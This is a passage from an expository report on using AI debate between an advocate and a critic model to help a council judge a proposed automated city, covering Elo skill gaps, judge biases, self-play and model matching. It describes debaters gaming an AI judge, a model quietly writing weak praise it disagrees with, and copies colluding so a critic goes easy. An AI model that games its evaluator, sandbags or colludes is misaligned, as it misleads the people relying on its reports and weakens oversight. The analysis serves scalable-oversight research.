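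The tournament results support adding one debater's skill to another's more strongly than they support adding merit to skill. The formula gives every debater the same number of points for being right, but Khan and colleagues found that being right helped better debaters more. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) allows for a similar pattern in chess, where moving first may matter more among stronger players.

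If futures behave like this, merit has no single value, because it depends on how skilled the equally matched describers are. Two poor describers might bring the city to 55% approval, and two excellent ones might bring it to 75% because they find more of what is good about it. The level of skill therefore has to be specified. It seems reasonable to prefer the better pair, provided that its skill lies in finding relevant facts and not in rhetoric.

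### One skill number for each role

Rating each model's skill at praising and criticising separately is better than giving it one overall rating. Engels and colleagues found that gains in general ability did not help opposing roles equally. In Mafia, a party game in which one hidden player deceives the rest, more capable models improved faster at detecting the deceiver than at deceiving. When one model hid a flaw in code and another looked for it, hiding improved faster than finding. The paper's debate experiment compared judges with debaters, so it doesn't show whether better models improve faster at praise or at criticism.

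Even two numbers may be too few to describe a model's skill at arguing. Engels and colleagues warn that models may argue some perspectives more effectively than others, whether or not those perspectives are true. A model might criticize a city's policing well but its transport poorly, so its skill as a critic of the city would depend on which topic the council cared about.

Separate ratings for each role also make it harder to define equal skill. If ten advocates and ten critics described the same city in every combination, adding 50 points to every advocate's rating and subtracting 50 from the city's merit would leave all hundred predicted approvals unchanged. The experimenter could rank the advocates and rank the critics, but could not tell whether the advocates as a group were better at praising than the critics were at criticising. The experimenter has to settle that by convention, for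 example by choosing a varied set of futures and declaring their average merit neutral.

### A different evaluator, a different gap

The size of the gaps in the tournament depended on which of three models was the judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts led its single-draft version by 214 Elo points when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, 171 when it was Claude 2.1 and 102 when it was GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The order of the debaters varies less from judge to judge than the size of the gaps between them. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), seven models judged tournaments between the same four debaters, and six of them ranked the debaters identically. The seventh and weakest judge, Mistral 7B, could not tell the debaters apart, so its judgments showed hardly any skill gap.

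A stronger judge does not always make the describers matter more. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, when a larger model rejudged existing debates about programming problems, the advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.033 on the paper's measure, because the larger judge could find more of the errors without a critic. But on the story questions, stronger judges widened the gaps between debaters. The council's situation is closer to the story questions, because the council cannot inspect the city as a judge can inspect a program.

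Human and AI evaluators may also respond differently. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not help weaker AI models correct their judgments the way it had helped people. A gap measured with an AI evaluator might therefore be wrong for a council of people.

The evaluator can also become less reliable over time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that judges' reliability fell as debaters trained against them. The paper suggests that the speed of this decline may affect accuracy more than the judge's initial quality. If a vendor trained its advocate on the council's evaluator, an old measurement could understate the gap in skill.

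Another problem with using an AI evaluator's stated confidence as approval is that it can be badly wrong. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a way to fit Bradley-Terry ratings to stated probabilities instead of to wins and losses, which preserves the difference between a 51% verdict and a 99% one. But Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes remained more than 98% confident after they reversed its verdict just by swapping the positions of the answers. On the Elo scale, a change from 98% for to 98% against is more than 1,350 points, far larger than any skill gap in the tournament. Running the evaluator many times in both orders and counting its verdicts would be safer.

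### When more skill stops helping

In the formula, approval keeps rising towards 100% as the advocate improves, but in practice there may be a limit. Once the critic has described the logged journeys, the refused residents and the unexplained list, it may have little to add, so a more capable critic would write much the same text.

Engels and colleagues build such limits into their account of skill. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play a game at all, and small improvements don't help. Above that level, its skill rises linearly with its general ability until a second, higher level, where it stops rising. They tested this with a game in which players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and the first to say 21 wins. More capable models wrote better programs for playing it until they found the perfect strategy, after which extra ability made no difference.

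The effect of a lead in general ability also depends on how much skill each point of that ability adds in a model's role. If each point adds half a point of skill at praising, a vendor's model with a 400-point lead on a general leaderboard has only a 200-point lead as an advocate. If both models have already reached the upper limit of skill in their roles, the leaderboard lead doesn't shift the verdict any further.

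The 400-point row of the first table is therefore the least reliable. It could overstate the effect if the weaker describer can mention everything relevant. But there is no perfect strategy for describing a city that would show when a description is complete. A persuasive writer can also change the emphasis, order and tone, which may keep influencing the evaluator after both describers have run out of facts.

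## What stronger debaters do and how judges respond

An Elo rating records how often a model wins, but not how. The advocate for the automated city might lead the critic by 100 points because it has found more facts about the city, writes more clearly, answers objections better, or has learned that this evaluator trusts long texts. The council should distinguish between these causes, which the Elo formula treats alike.

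Facts about the city should count, whoever finds them. Clear writing should count only as far as it helps the evaluator understand the facts. If a longer text or a more confident tone raises approval without adding information, the extra approval is a mistake. A sound answer to an objection should also count, because it removes a bad reason for rejecting the city. But a false objection is still false if the advocate fails to answer it. Anything a writer gains from the evaluator's errors should not count.

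The council should take facts into account, but they can still mislead it if one debater is better at finding them than the other. Suppose the advocate finds ten of the city's twelve main benefits and the critic finds three of its twelve main faults. Every sentence the council reads may be true and relevant, but the overall picture will still be too favourable. The council could correct for a difference in style by ignoring style, but to correct for this difference it would need to know the nine missing faults.

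### Finding the evidence

Khan and colleagues counted the quotations in their story debates. Among debaters with the same underlying model, the stronger ones used more quotations that the software could match to the story. Stronger debaters also tended to use longer quotations, while weaker ones were more likely to invent or repeat them. GPT-4-Turbo was stronger overall than the Claude models, even though they quoted most often, in shorter passages.

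A training experiment gives similar evidence. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, by having it debate copies of itself about the same kind of stories. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on human verdicts. It estimated how likely each side was to be right, and training favored speeches that raised the estimate for the debater's own side, with no separate reward for quoting or being right. By the end, the model won 82.5% of its debates against the version it started from, and its speeches contained 96% more quoted words. When both sides had improved together, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a small gain compared with the debater's gain in winning.

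Khan and colleagues found that the judge became less accurate when they removed the quotations, but more accurate when they kept the quotations and removed the arguments. The debaters' arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one.

A council could try something similar by having someone reduce both descriptions to lists of checked facts. If approval of the city is 64% with the full texts and 55% with the lists, the writing accounts for the difference. Some of that effect could be legitimate, since a bare list may leave out an explanation the council needs. The lists also would not make up for a poor search, because they can contain only what the two writers found.

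Poor searching is a common problem. Khan and colleagues traced 67% of human judges' wrong verdicts in debates at least partly to poor quotations from the correct side, and 26% to its failure to respond adequately to the opponent. (One wrong verdict could have several causes.)

### Presenting it

Judges also respond to features of an argument other than its evidence, such as length. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo rated the longer ones higher. They regard this as a bias, because their AI judges favoured longer arguments even when these were worse, and they set strict word limits in the main tournament to contain it. Some of the advantage may have been deserved, since a longer argument has room for more evidence. Giving the advocate and the critic the same word limit would be a simple way to deal with the problem, whether or not the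 advantage is deserved.

Explanation is harder to classify than length because it can both help and mislead the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed answers to visual logic puzzles and the older Opus 4.5 judged them. In one version the judge saw only the puzzle and the answer, and in another it also read the proposer's defence, with no critic present. The defence reduced the share of verdicts that rejected a correct answer from 21.0% to 2.5%, but it raised the share that accepted a wrong answer from 16.0% to 27.7%. The judge made fewer errors in total but more errors that favoured the proposer.

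In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal extended their experiments to mathematics problems, where an unopposed defence made all three judges worse. The judges' macro-F1 scores, which average how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones (1 is perfect), fell from 0.64 to 0.54, from 0.75 to 0.68 and from 0.63 to 0.54. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the defence often led judges to agree with wrong answers. An advocate's account of how the city's police system works could either help or mislead the council, which would have trouble telling which had happened.

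A debater can quote evidence accurately and still overstate what it proves. Arnesen and colleagues print a sample debate about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling together. One debater quotes a character who looks forward to building a community and having many babies, and claims that the story explicitly describes a missionary expedition. The other quotes the grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars and claims that the story explicitly gives money as the motive. Software can confirm that a sentence appears in the story, but not that it supports the conclusion. The critic of the city could likewise report accurately that the system logs every journey and then call the city a police state, which is the critic's conclusion and not evidence.

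### Hearing both sides and answering them

A judge in a debate gets three things that a judge hearing a single consultant does not: the other side's evidence, the chance to compare the two sides directly, and each side's replies. To separate the effects of these, Arnesen and colleagues added two forms of consultancy to the original, which they call single consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the experimenters average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants together, but neither consultant has seen the other's case.

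| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy | Equivalent for the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% | One description |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, results averaged | 72% | Both descriptions, read apart |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, without replies | 75% | Both descriptions, read together |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% | Both descriptions, with replies |

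The judge's accuracy rose four points when the judge heard the other side in a separate session, and three more when the judge read the two sides together. Debate added the last two points, but these may not come from the replies, because the debaters and the consultants were trained differently. Debates with one speech per side, which left no room for replies, gave the same accuracy as debates with two. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that the judge gained more from seeing both sides' evidence than from rebuttal.

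Averaging the two consultants' sessions helps because it cancels the judge's general tendency to agree, as long as that tendency is equally strong towards both. Before its extra training, GPT-4-Turbo sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. For the city, averaging the 80% approval after the favourable text and the 30% after the damning one gives 55%.

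These results favour reading the two descriptions together, but they come from equally skilled consultants, which were copies of one model, so they cannot show how large a skill gap would make reading them separately the better choice. Under the additive formula, a joint verdict contains the whole skill gap, while the midpoint of the bracket contains half of it. A council with unequal writers may therefore have to give up some accuracy from direct comparison to reduce the stronger writer's influence.

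Replies can also change verdicts without improving them. One of the pairs in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used Qwen3-4B, a very small model, as the judge. Adding replies moved 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejecting the proposed answer to accepting it, and 28 the other way, but its macro-F1 did not rise. In the pairs with the most capable judges, replies changed 1% to 6% of verdicts.

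### What a weak critic costs

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that a critic helps only if it notices something the judge would have missed, but treats this as a hypothesis because it tested only five pairs of models. In each pair, the larger model proposed an answer and also served as the critic, which could accept or dispute the answer. The smaller model judged. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, where it was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it read the answer alone. In the other two pairs, the critic had no real advantage over the judge and made no measurable difference.

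By this rule, a critic can miss many wrong answers and still be useful. The paper's counts imply that Opus 4.6, as critic, accepted 51% of the wrong answers it reviewed. Its criticism still raised Opus 4.5's macro-F1 from 0.62 with an unopposed proposer to 0.77, because Opus 4.5 did so poorly without it. The critic gpt-oss-120B missed a similar share, 53%, but did not help gpt-oss-20B, which was already about as good at the task. A city council knows very little about the city on its own, so even a mediocre critic should help.

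A judge that depends on a critic also adopts the critic's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues report the judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly, separately for when the critic was right and when it was wrong.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
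| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

When the critic was wrong, the judges did about as well as guessing. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly accepting what the critic said, despite instructions to check everything themselves. They warn against comparing the rows, because a better critic fails on fewer and probably harder questions. Comparisons within each row have a similar problem. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder for the judge too, so the critic's mistake may not account for the whole drop.

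The critics' most common mistake was missing faults. They disputed between 1% and 16% of the correct answers but accepted between 22% and 53% of the wrong ones. An AI reviewer read samples of the missed faults and found that in at least 85% of them the critic had adopted the proposer's framing of the problem. For instance, the critic tested the proposer's rule on the proposer's chosen examples without checking whether a different rule was correct. A weak critic of the city might similarly dispute the advocate's figures for road deaths and waiting times but overlook people who cannot get a ride.

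Putting the same effort into a second advocate does not fill this gap. When two independent consultants each proposed and defended an answer to the programming problems, the larger of two judges improved only by an amount that could be due to chance, and the smaller one got worse.

A missed fault is more serious for the council because it cannot inspect the city the way a judge can inspect a program. If the critic never mentions the four thousand refused residents, the council reads the same two texts it would have read if the system had refused nobody, and its verdict would not reveal the omission.

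The damage from a weak critic therefore also depends on the future it is criticizing. If a city has an obvious fault, such as a visibly broken transport network, a weak critic will still make most of the criticisms the city deserves. If the worst fault is a confidential list, it may miss nearly all of them. A single number for the skill gap averages over these cases. Unlike the critics in these experiments, the council's critic must attack the city and cannot simply approve it. This might make it search harder, but it could also settle for a minor complaint or invent one.

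### Winning through the judge's errors

Debaters who learn what a judge rewards may learn to exploit its errors. Researchers call this judge hacking, and it can happen without any intention to deceive. If training rewards winning, and an empty phrase helps a debater win with a particular judge, the debater will learn to use that phrase more often.

The consultants that Arnesen and colleagues trained show signs of this. They convinced the judge in 36% of sessions before training and about half after it, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. The trained consultants used about 70% fewer quotations, a barely statistically significant drop, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters, trained on the same stories, shifted towards using more evidence. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent makes unsupported claims easier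 to notice, because the judge sees them beside better-supported ones.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a paper on training with rewards from an AI judge, describes cruder tricks. A debater trained without an opponent learned to use impersonation and to comment on the contest itself, for example by announcing that the judge was convinced. Similar habits appeared with both the standard judge and a deliberately weakened one. An advocate could do the same by writing that any reasonable council would approve the city.

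Replies were more useful in that experiment than in the ones above. The second debater easily swayed the weakened judge, but when the first debater could answer, accuracy came close to the standard judge's accuracy without the extra turn. The paper calls this tentative evidence in favour of more turns. Replies may therefore help mainly when the judge cannot check claims for itself, although the verdicts of Qwen3-4B show that a weak judge does not always benefit. A council that reads two descriptions without replies has no such protection against a false statement in the second one.

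A judge can also make errors that nobody set out to exploit. One programming problem in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* required a program to print 1 when its input was 0, but the proposed program printed 4. The critic pointed to this case but mistakenly said the program printed 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied that the program had a special rule for this input, though it had none, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

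The presence of a critic seems to have made gpt-oss-20B a less careful judge. Among the verdicts it got right, the AI reviewer found that it had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. The more capable judges kept checking in nearly all cases. These rates depend on the AI reviewer's labels, which no human had verified, but the drop is large. A judge that stops checking is easy to exploit because a confident false statement can then persuade it as well as a true one.

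### Why the gap changes with the judge

A model's lead should survive a change of judge better if it rests on evidence rather than on one judge's weaknesses. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, judge the same models. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean that one set of rates predicts the other perfectly. For the consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so much of what they had learned seems to have worked mainly on the judge used in their training. However, both judges came from OpenAI and may share weaknesses that another company's judge would not.

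Judges may also differ in what they find persuasive even when no debater has been trained against them. Khan and colleagues had people judge some debates by Claude 2.1 with 4 drafts, which AI judges had rated at 79, and others by GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts, rated at −60. The human results for the two were very similar despite the 139-point gap. This suggests that people would have rated the two models closer together, though it doesn't measure the gap directly because the models did not debate each other.

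A judge's preference for its own model family could also widen or narrow a gap between debaters. The evidence for such a preference in debates is mixed. Kenton and colleagues suspected that it affected their ratings, while Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges ranked debaters built on their own model more highly. Neither group designed an experiment to isolate the preference, which would require holding the arguments fixed and comparing judges of similar ability from different families.

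Using a critic and judge from the same model family can cause problems even without favouritism. Elasky and colleagues tested only pairs from the same family, and they note that such models may fail on the same questions. If the council's critic and evaluator come from the same family, the evaluator may be especially unlikely to suspect the faults that the critic overlooks.

The council could measure the advocate's lead with several evaluators from different model families. If the lead is 150 points with one evaluator and about 20 with each of the others, something particular to the first evaluator probably explains most of it. The evaluators should be similarly capable, because one that can't tell good arguments from bad will narrow every gap. Agreement among them would make hacking and favouritism less likely, but they would all be reading the same two descriptions, so none of them would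 see the facts left out.

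## Using the same model on both sides

The simplest way to avoid a skill gap between the advocate and the critic is to use the same model for both. The council runs one copy in each role and keeps everything else as similar as it can.

### What to keep equal

In the story debates run by Khan and colleagues, two copies of the same model received nearly identical prompts, which explained the game, assigned an answer and included the debate so far. Each could read the whole story and make private notes. When one debater had 16 drafts, so did the other, and the same preference model selected the best draft for each. The researchers asked for arguments of about 100 words and rejected any outside a range of 70 to 150. They generated three times as many drafts as they needed so that enough would be the right length.

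In the city's case, the council would give both copies the same records, word limit and number of drafts. One prompt has to ask for praise and the other for criticism, but the council can keep the rest of the wording identical. It should also start each copy in a new session, since a copy that had just written the praise might carry its emphasis over into the criticism.

When the same model argues both sides, a vendor can't gain an advantage by supplying a newer model as advocate, because the critic gets the same upgrade. Using one model also helps with some smaller problems. An evaluator may prefer text from its own model family, but Khan and colleagues point out that this preference can't favour either side when copies of one model write both. Models also differ in how well they follow a word limit. GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to the 100-word target, while Claude 2.1 sometimes overshot by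 70 words. If Claude wrote both sides, they would at least have the same tendency to overshoot.

Researchers usually choose self-play because they want to study the gap between the debaters and the judge instead. Carro and colleagues, for example, kept the debaters the same and varied the judges, from small open models to recent commercial ones. Self-play is also convenient for training, because a model that argues against itself always has an opponent with the same knowledge.

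### The leftover

When one model plays both roles, the additive model becomes

approval in Elo points = merit + (the model's skill at praising − its skill at criticising).

The leftover term in brackets is zero only if the model is equally good at both roles. If the city gets 64% approval, which is +100 points, each row of the table would produce that result.

| Merit | Leftover | Approval with equally skilled describers |
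|---|---|---|
| +200 | −100 | 76% |
| +100 | 0 | 64% |
| 0 | +100 | 50% |
| −50 | +150 | 43% |

The council sees only the sum of the first two columns. Repeating the comparison a thousand times would measure the 64% more precisely but would not show which row is true. In the last row, a majority approves a city that deserves rejection.

Comparing futures is easier than judging one on its own. If a second plan gets 50% approval with the same model, and the leftover is the same for both plans, then the first plan has 100 points more merit. The council could rank ten plans this way without knowing whether any of them deserved a majority. But the ranking fails if the leftover changes from plan to plan, as it would if the model argued more skillfully for the plans it liked.

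Self-play accuracy on questions with a known answer is ambiguous in the same way, because it reflects both the advantage of defending the truth and any difficulty or reluctance the model has in defending falsehoods.

### Arguing against its own opinion

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models argue better for what they believe. The researchers collected 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put each question to every model five times and took the model's most common answer as its opinion. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

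Four models then debated one another before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words, and its prompt prohibited conceding. In one format, the debaters wrote simultaneously, each model argued both sides of every question, and the judge read each debate in both orders. In the other, the debaters took turns. The models' overall Elo ratings were similar in both formats.

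| Debater | Rating, writing simultaneously | Rating, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 110.7 | 107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

The researchers also gave each model two ratings, one for debates in which it argued for its own opinion and one for debates in which it argued against it. All four models were rated higher when they argued for their own opinion. When the debaters took turns, the difference was fairly small for o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and larger for the other two, so its size did not simply follow overall skill. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as persuasive as o3 when each argued for its own opinion, although o3's overall rating was about 100 points higher.

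These debates were between different models, so they don't directly show what happens when a model argues against a copy of itself. They do suggest that the copy whose assigned side matches the model's opinion would have an advantage. If the model thinks the city is a bad idea, the critic would have that advantage.

However, the judge's own opinions could explain much of this result. On a given question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. If the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, the debaters would win more often when arguing for those opinions, even if they argued both sides equally well. This would explain the differences between models only if some models agreed with the judge more often than others.

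A second test makes the result harder to interpret as a difference in skill. Carro and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 compare arguments that one model had written for and against its own opinion, without telling GPT-5 which were which. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that defending something one doesn't believe takes more effort and produces more elaborate text, as lying does in people, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds for AI. GPT-5 may also be biased. Still, the arguments that looked better won less often, so a council can't detect the remaining imbalance by having someone grade the two descriptions for quality.

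Using one model does not remove the effect of speaking order either. Each pair of models held 290 debates in which they took turns. If order made no difference, the second speaker should have won about 145, but it won significantly more than that in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Part of this advantage may come from how the experiment assigned the sides. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own, and models often switched to the side that such a judge would prefer. The real judge had no assigned opinions. The second speaker got the other side, which may often have been easier to defend.

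The council can avoid most order effects by having the two copies write without seeing each other's text and by showing the evaluator the texts in both orders. If the council wants to know the model's own opinion of the city, it should ask before assigning roles and without describing the evaluator.

### Conceding and refusing

Forbidding a model to concede does not always work. Khan and colleagues chose story questions partly because a long story usually contains something a debater can quote in support of a wrong answer. On other benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics, debaters with the wrong answer often conceded or pointed out the errors in their own arguments, and rewording the prompts did not solve the problem. Rewording a small part of the consultants' prompt even made it worse, with concessions affecting another 3% of the questions.

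Revision also increased concessions, because answering the criticism sometimes required evidence that the wrong side did not have. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise its argument.

Khan and colleagues advise against giving the wrong side a special prompt that explains deceptive strategies, for four reasons. A model whose prompt reveals that its answer is wrong is more likely to concede. Different prompts may also cause slight differences in behaviour that show the judge which side is which. In reinforcement learning, copies rewarded for convincing the judge should work from identical prompts. Finally, outside an experiment there may be nobody who knows which answer is wrong. This last reason also applies to the city, because a council that gave the advocate extra encouragement when it suspected the city was hard to defend would be building that suspicion into the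 comparison.

Developers train most commercial models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Suppose such a model objects to the way the city denies rides to certain residents, and the council tells it to praise the city. It might refuse, which the council would notice. It might write the praise but add that denying the rides is hard to justify, which is the critic's job. Or it might pick weaker benefits and describe them without much conviction. The council couldn't distinguish this last response from an honest account of a city with few benefits.

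In all three cases, the model's opinion of the city affects the verdict by changing how well the model praises it. This might not be harmful if the opinion is sound, but then the council could ask for the opinion directly and skip the two descriptions. It is uncertain how often models would respond in each way, because these experiments used stories, exam questions and moral dilemmas rather than descriptions of a future.

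The remaining difference in skill could also favour the advocate. A model as lenient as the critics that Elasky and colleagues studied might praise the city readily and criticise it only mildly.

### When training favours one role

Training can change the remaining gap in skill even when both roles use the same model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained one model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on problems like those in school mathematics competitions. The model acted as a solver in some runs and as a critic in others, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but different prompts. A smaller judge, whose weights stayed fixed, gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25.

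The researchers compared three formats. In the first, the judge read only the solution. The second added a critique, and the third added the solver's reply to the critique.

Sharing weights did not keep the roles balanced. In early experiments with no word limit on critiques, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques and replies, but not solutions, to 50, 100 or 150 words. At 150 words, the critic still dominated occasionally, and it used more bold type and emphatic language.

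The rule that balanced this game therefore treated the two roles differently. An equal word limit might favour either the advocate or the critic, even though it is easy to defend as fair. For example, a critic can describe one serious fault in fifty words, while an advocate may need several hundred to show that a city works well.

Training also made the critic more willing to attack. It often conceded at first but rarely did later. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to give the strongest evidence against any solution. After training, it behaved the same way with either prompt, pointing out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbling over the wording of the problem. The reward had overridden the instruction to be fair. A council might therefore get a reluctant critic if it uses an ordinary model, or one that objects to everything if it trains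 the critic to win.

The solver and critic improved at different rates. In games between solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training, the critic clearly improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the solver for about the first 40%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from it. Even if two copies of a model have the same knowledge of the city, persuading the evaluator may be harder in one role than in the other.

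With the word limits in place, self-play still helped the solver. Its peak accuracy on new problems was about 75%, compared with 73% when it trained without a critic, and it kept that accuracy for longer. But the paper warns that learning one role may interfere with learning the other, and that giving each role its own weights would double the memory required.

### Shared blind spots and collusion

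Even if using the same model removed any difference in skill, the council might read two descriptions that omit the same thing. Suppose any one model has a 30% chance of overlooking what the automated city does to neighbouring towns. Two models that overlook things independently will both miss the towns 9% of the time, while two copies that always overlook the same things will both miss them 30% of the time. Real copies probably fall between these rates, because their drafts vary at random and their roles lead them to look for different things. Two models from different companies would also both miss the towns more than 9% of the time if they had learned from much the same text.

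In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the same model played both proposer and critic. Shared blind spots could explain why the critics so often adopted the proposer's framing, but that framing might have misled critics from other model families too.

Two copies might also cooperate when they are supposed to compete. If the model favours approval, the critic could complain about waiting times and leave out the refused residents. The copies could do this without exchanging messages, because each could guess what the other would do from what it would do itself. The risk seems greatest when the vendor supplies the model.

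Rewards like those in the mathematics experiment discourage cooperation, because one role can gain only what the other loses. But a council that uses an untrained copy for each role rewards neither, and a model with a strong preference about the outcome might accept losing as the critic. This concern is so far theoretical, and the debate experiments described here did not test for it. A critic that went easy on purpose would be hard to detect from the texts alone, since a critic might also be mild because it is incompetent or found little wrong.

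### Adding a second model or more effort

A model from another family could reduce both risks, but replacing one of the copies with it would bring back the gap between models. The council could instead ask it to list important features of the city that neither description mentions, check the list, and give it to both copies before they write their final versions. The other model would then contribute facts without writing anything that the evaluator reads.

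The council could also repeat the whole comparison with the second model in both roles. Suppose approval is 64% with the first model and 48% with the second, or +100 and −14 in Elo points. If the city's merit is the same in both comparisons, the two leftovers differ by 114 points. The council would then know that its verdict depended on the choice of model, though not which model was closer to the truth. It would learn less if the two results agreed, because models with similar training might lean the same way on the city.

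*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a result that seems to count against outside critics. In preliminary runs, using critics that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic, and the researchers concluded that the two roles need to train together. Perhaps these critics did not help because a solver in training can keep adapting to a critic that never changes. If so, the problem would not arise when each model writes a single description and neither is in training.

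Another option is to give the weaker role extra help, for example by selecting a reluctant advocate's argument from more drafts. Khan and colleagues found that the preference model's ratings varied more among drafts for the wrong answer, so picking the highest-rated draft avoids many poor arguments. But extra drafts helped GPT-3.5-Turbo so much in the tournament that a similar gain could turn a small disadvantage into a big lead.

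They also expect that models trained only to be helpful, without the training that makes them reluctant, would be better at defending wrong answers. Such a model might praise the city without hesitation, but it might also be more willing to invent benefits.

The council needs to know how large the remaining skill gap is to decide how many extra drafts the weaker role needs. It can't learn this from approvals of a single city. It would have to rate the model separately as an advocate and as a critic, using contests against other models over many different futures.

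## Matching the two models by Elo rating

Two copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. Two different models would probably overlook different things, but one may be more persuasive. The council could try to keep this variety and avoid unequal skill by first rating candidate models in many practice contests, judged by the evaluator that will later judge the city. It would then pick an advocate and a critic with equal ratings.

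### Running the contests

Two models picked at random will rarely be equally skilled, so the council needs a pool with many levels of skill. Khan and colleagues made twenty debaters from four models by varying how the models drafted and revised their arguments, and the council could do the same.

*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) ranked nine language models using a round-robin tournament, in which every model debated every other. The 25 topics were open-ended, such as whether alternative energy can effectively replace fossil fuels. These topics have no answer key, so they resemble the dispute about the city more than story questions do. Each pair debated each topic twice, with GPT-4 as the judge, which made 50 debates for each of the 36 pairs and 1,800 in all.

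Moniri and colleagues had the models swap places for the second debate. Because the first speaker always argued the same side of a topic, the swap cancels the effects of both side and speaking order but doesn't show how large either effect was. The council should likewise have each model serve as both advocate and critic for every practice future.

The number of debates in a round-robin grows quickly as debaters are added. With twenty debaters and 582 debates per match, it would be more than 110,000. The Swiss tournament that Khan and colleagues ran took about 23,000 because each debater met only four opponents.

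The starting order matters in such a short tournament because a debater that starts too high or too low may run out of matches before it faces opponents of similar skill. Khan and colleagues initially ranked all seven GPT-4-Turbo debaters above every Claude debater, but Claude 2.1 with 16 drafts finished fourth. Under their rule, twenty players need five rounds, but they stopped after four to save money because the ratings already looked representative.

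Swiss pairing suits a council looking for an equal pair, because most of the debates are between closely matched debaters. It is less suitable for measuring large gaps. The strongest and weakest debaters may never meet, and the council must then estimate the gap between them from a chain of matches between debaters with similar records.

The council should record every debate, including pairs in which each model wins one. Moniri and colleagues counted a topic as a win only if the same model won both debates on it, and otherwise called it a draw. GPT-4 beat Llama-3-70b on 13 topics, lost none and drew 12. If the draws are left out, GPT-4 appears unbeatable. If each draw means that the models won one debate each, GPT-4 won 38 of the 50 debates, or 76%, which is a lead of 200 Elo points.

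### Fitting the ratings

A computer then searches for the ratings whose predicted win rates best fit the observed ones. Khan and colleagues used least squares, which minimises

Σ (predicted win rate − observed win rate)².

Kenton and colleagues instead used maximum likelihood, which picks the ratings that make the observed results most probable. They found that it worked better when there were few debates.

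The methods differ in how they treat lopsided matches. Suppose the ratings predict win rates of 50% for one match and 90% for another, and the observed rates are 55% and 95%. Least squares penalises the two misses equally, while maximum likelihood penalises the second more than three times as heavily as the first, because chance is less likely to produce a miss of that size near 90%. Neither method can give a finite rating to a debater that has won every debate, since a higher rating always fits better.

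Elo ratings have no natural starting point, so experimenters set one debater's rating to zero. Khan and colleagues chose Claude 2.1 with a single draft. The size of a point can also vary. Kenton and colleagues print 500 in the Elo formula instead of the usual 400, so a 100-point lead on their scale means winning 61% of debates rather than 64%. A council that borrows ratings from different sources should convert them to win rates before comparing them.

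Experimenters usually estimate the error in the ratings by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of results at random from the old set, allowing repeats, and fit the ratings again. Khan and colleagues did this 1,000 times. The spread of the fitted ratings shows how much they depend on which debates were in the sample.

### How much error remains

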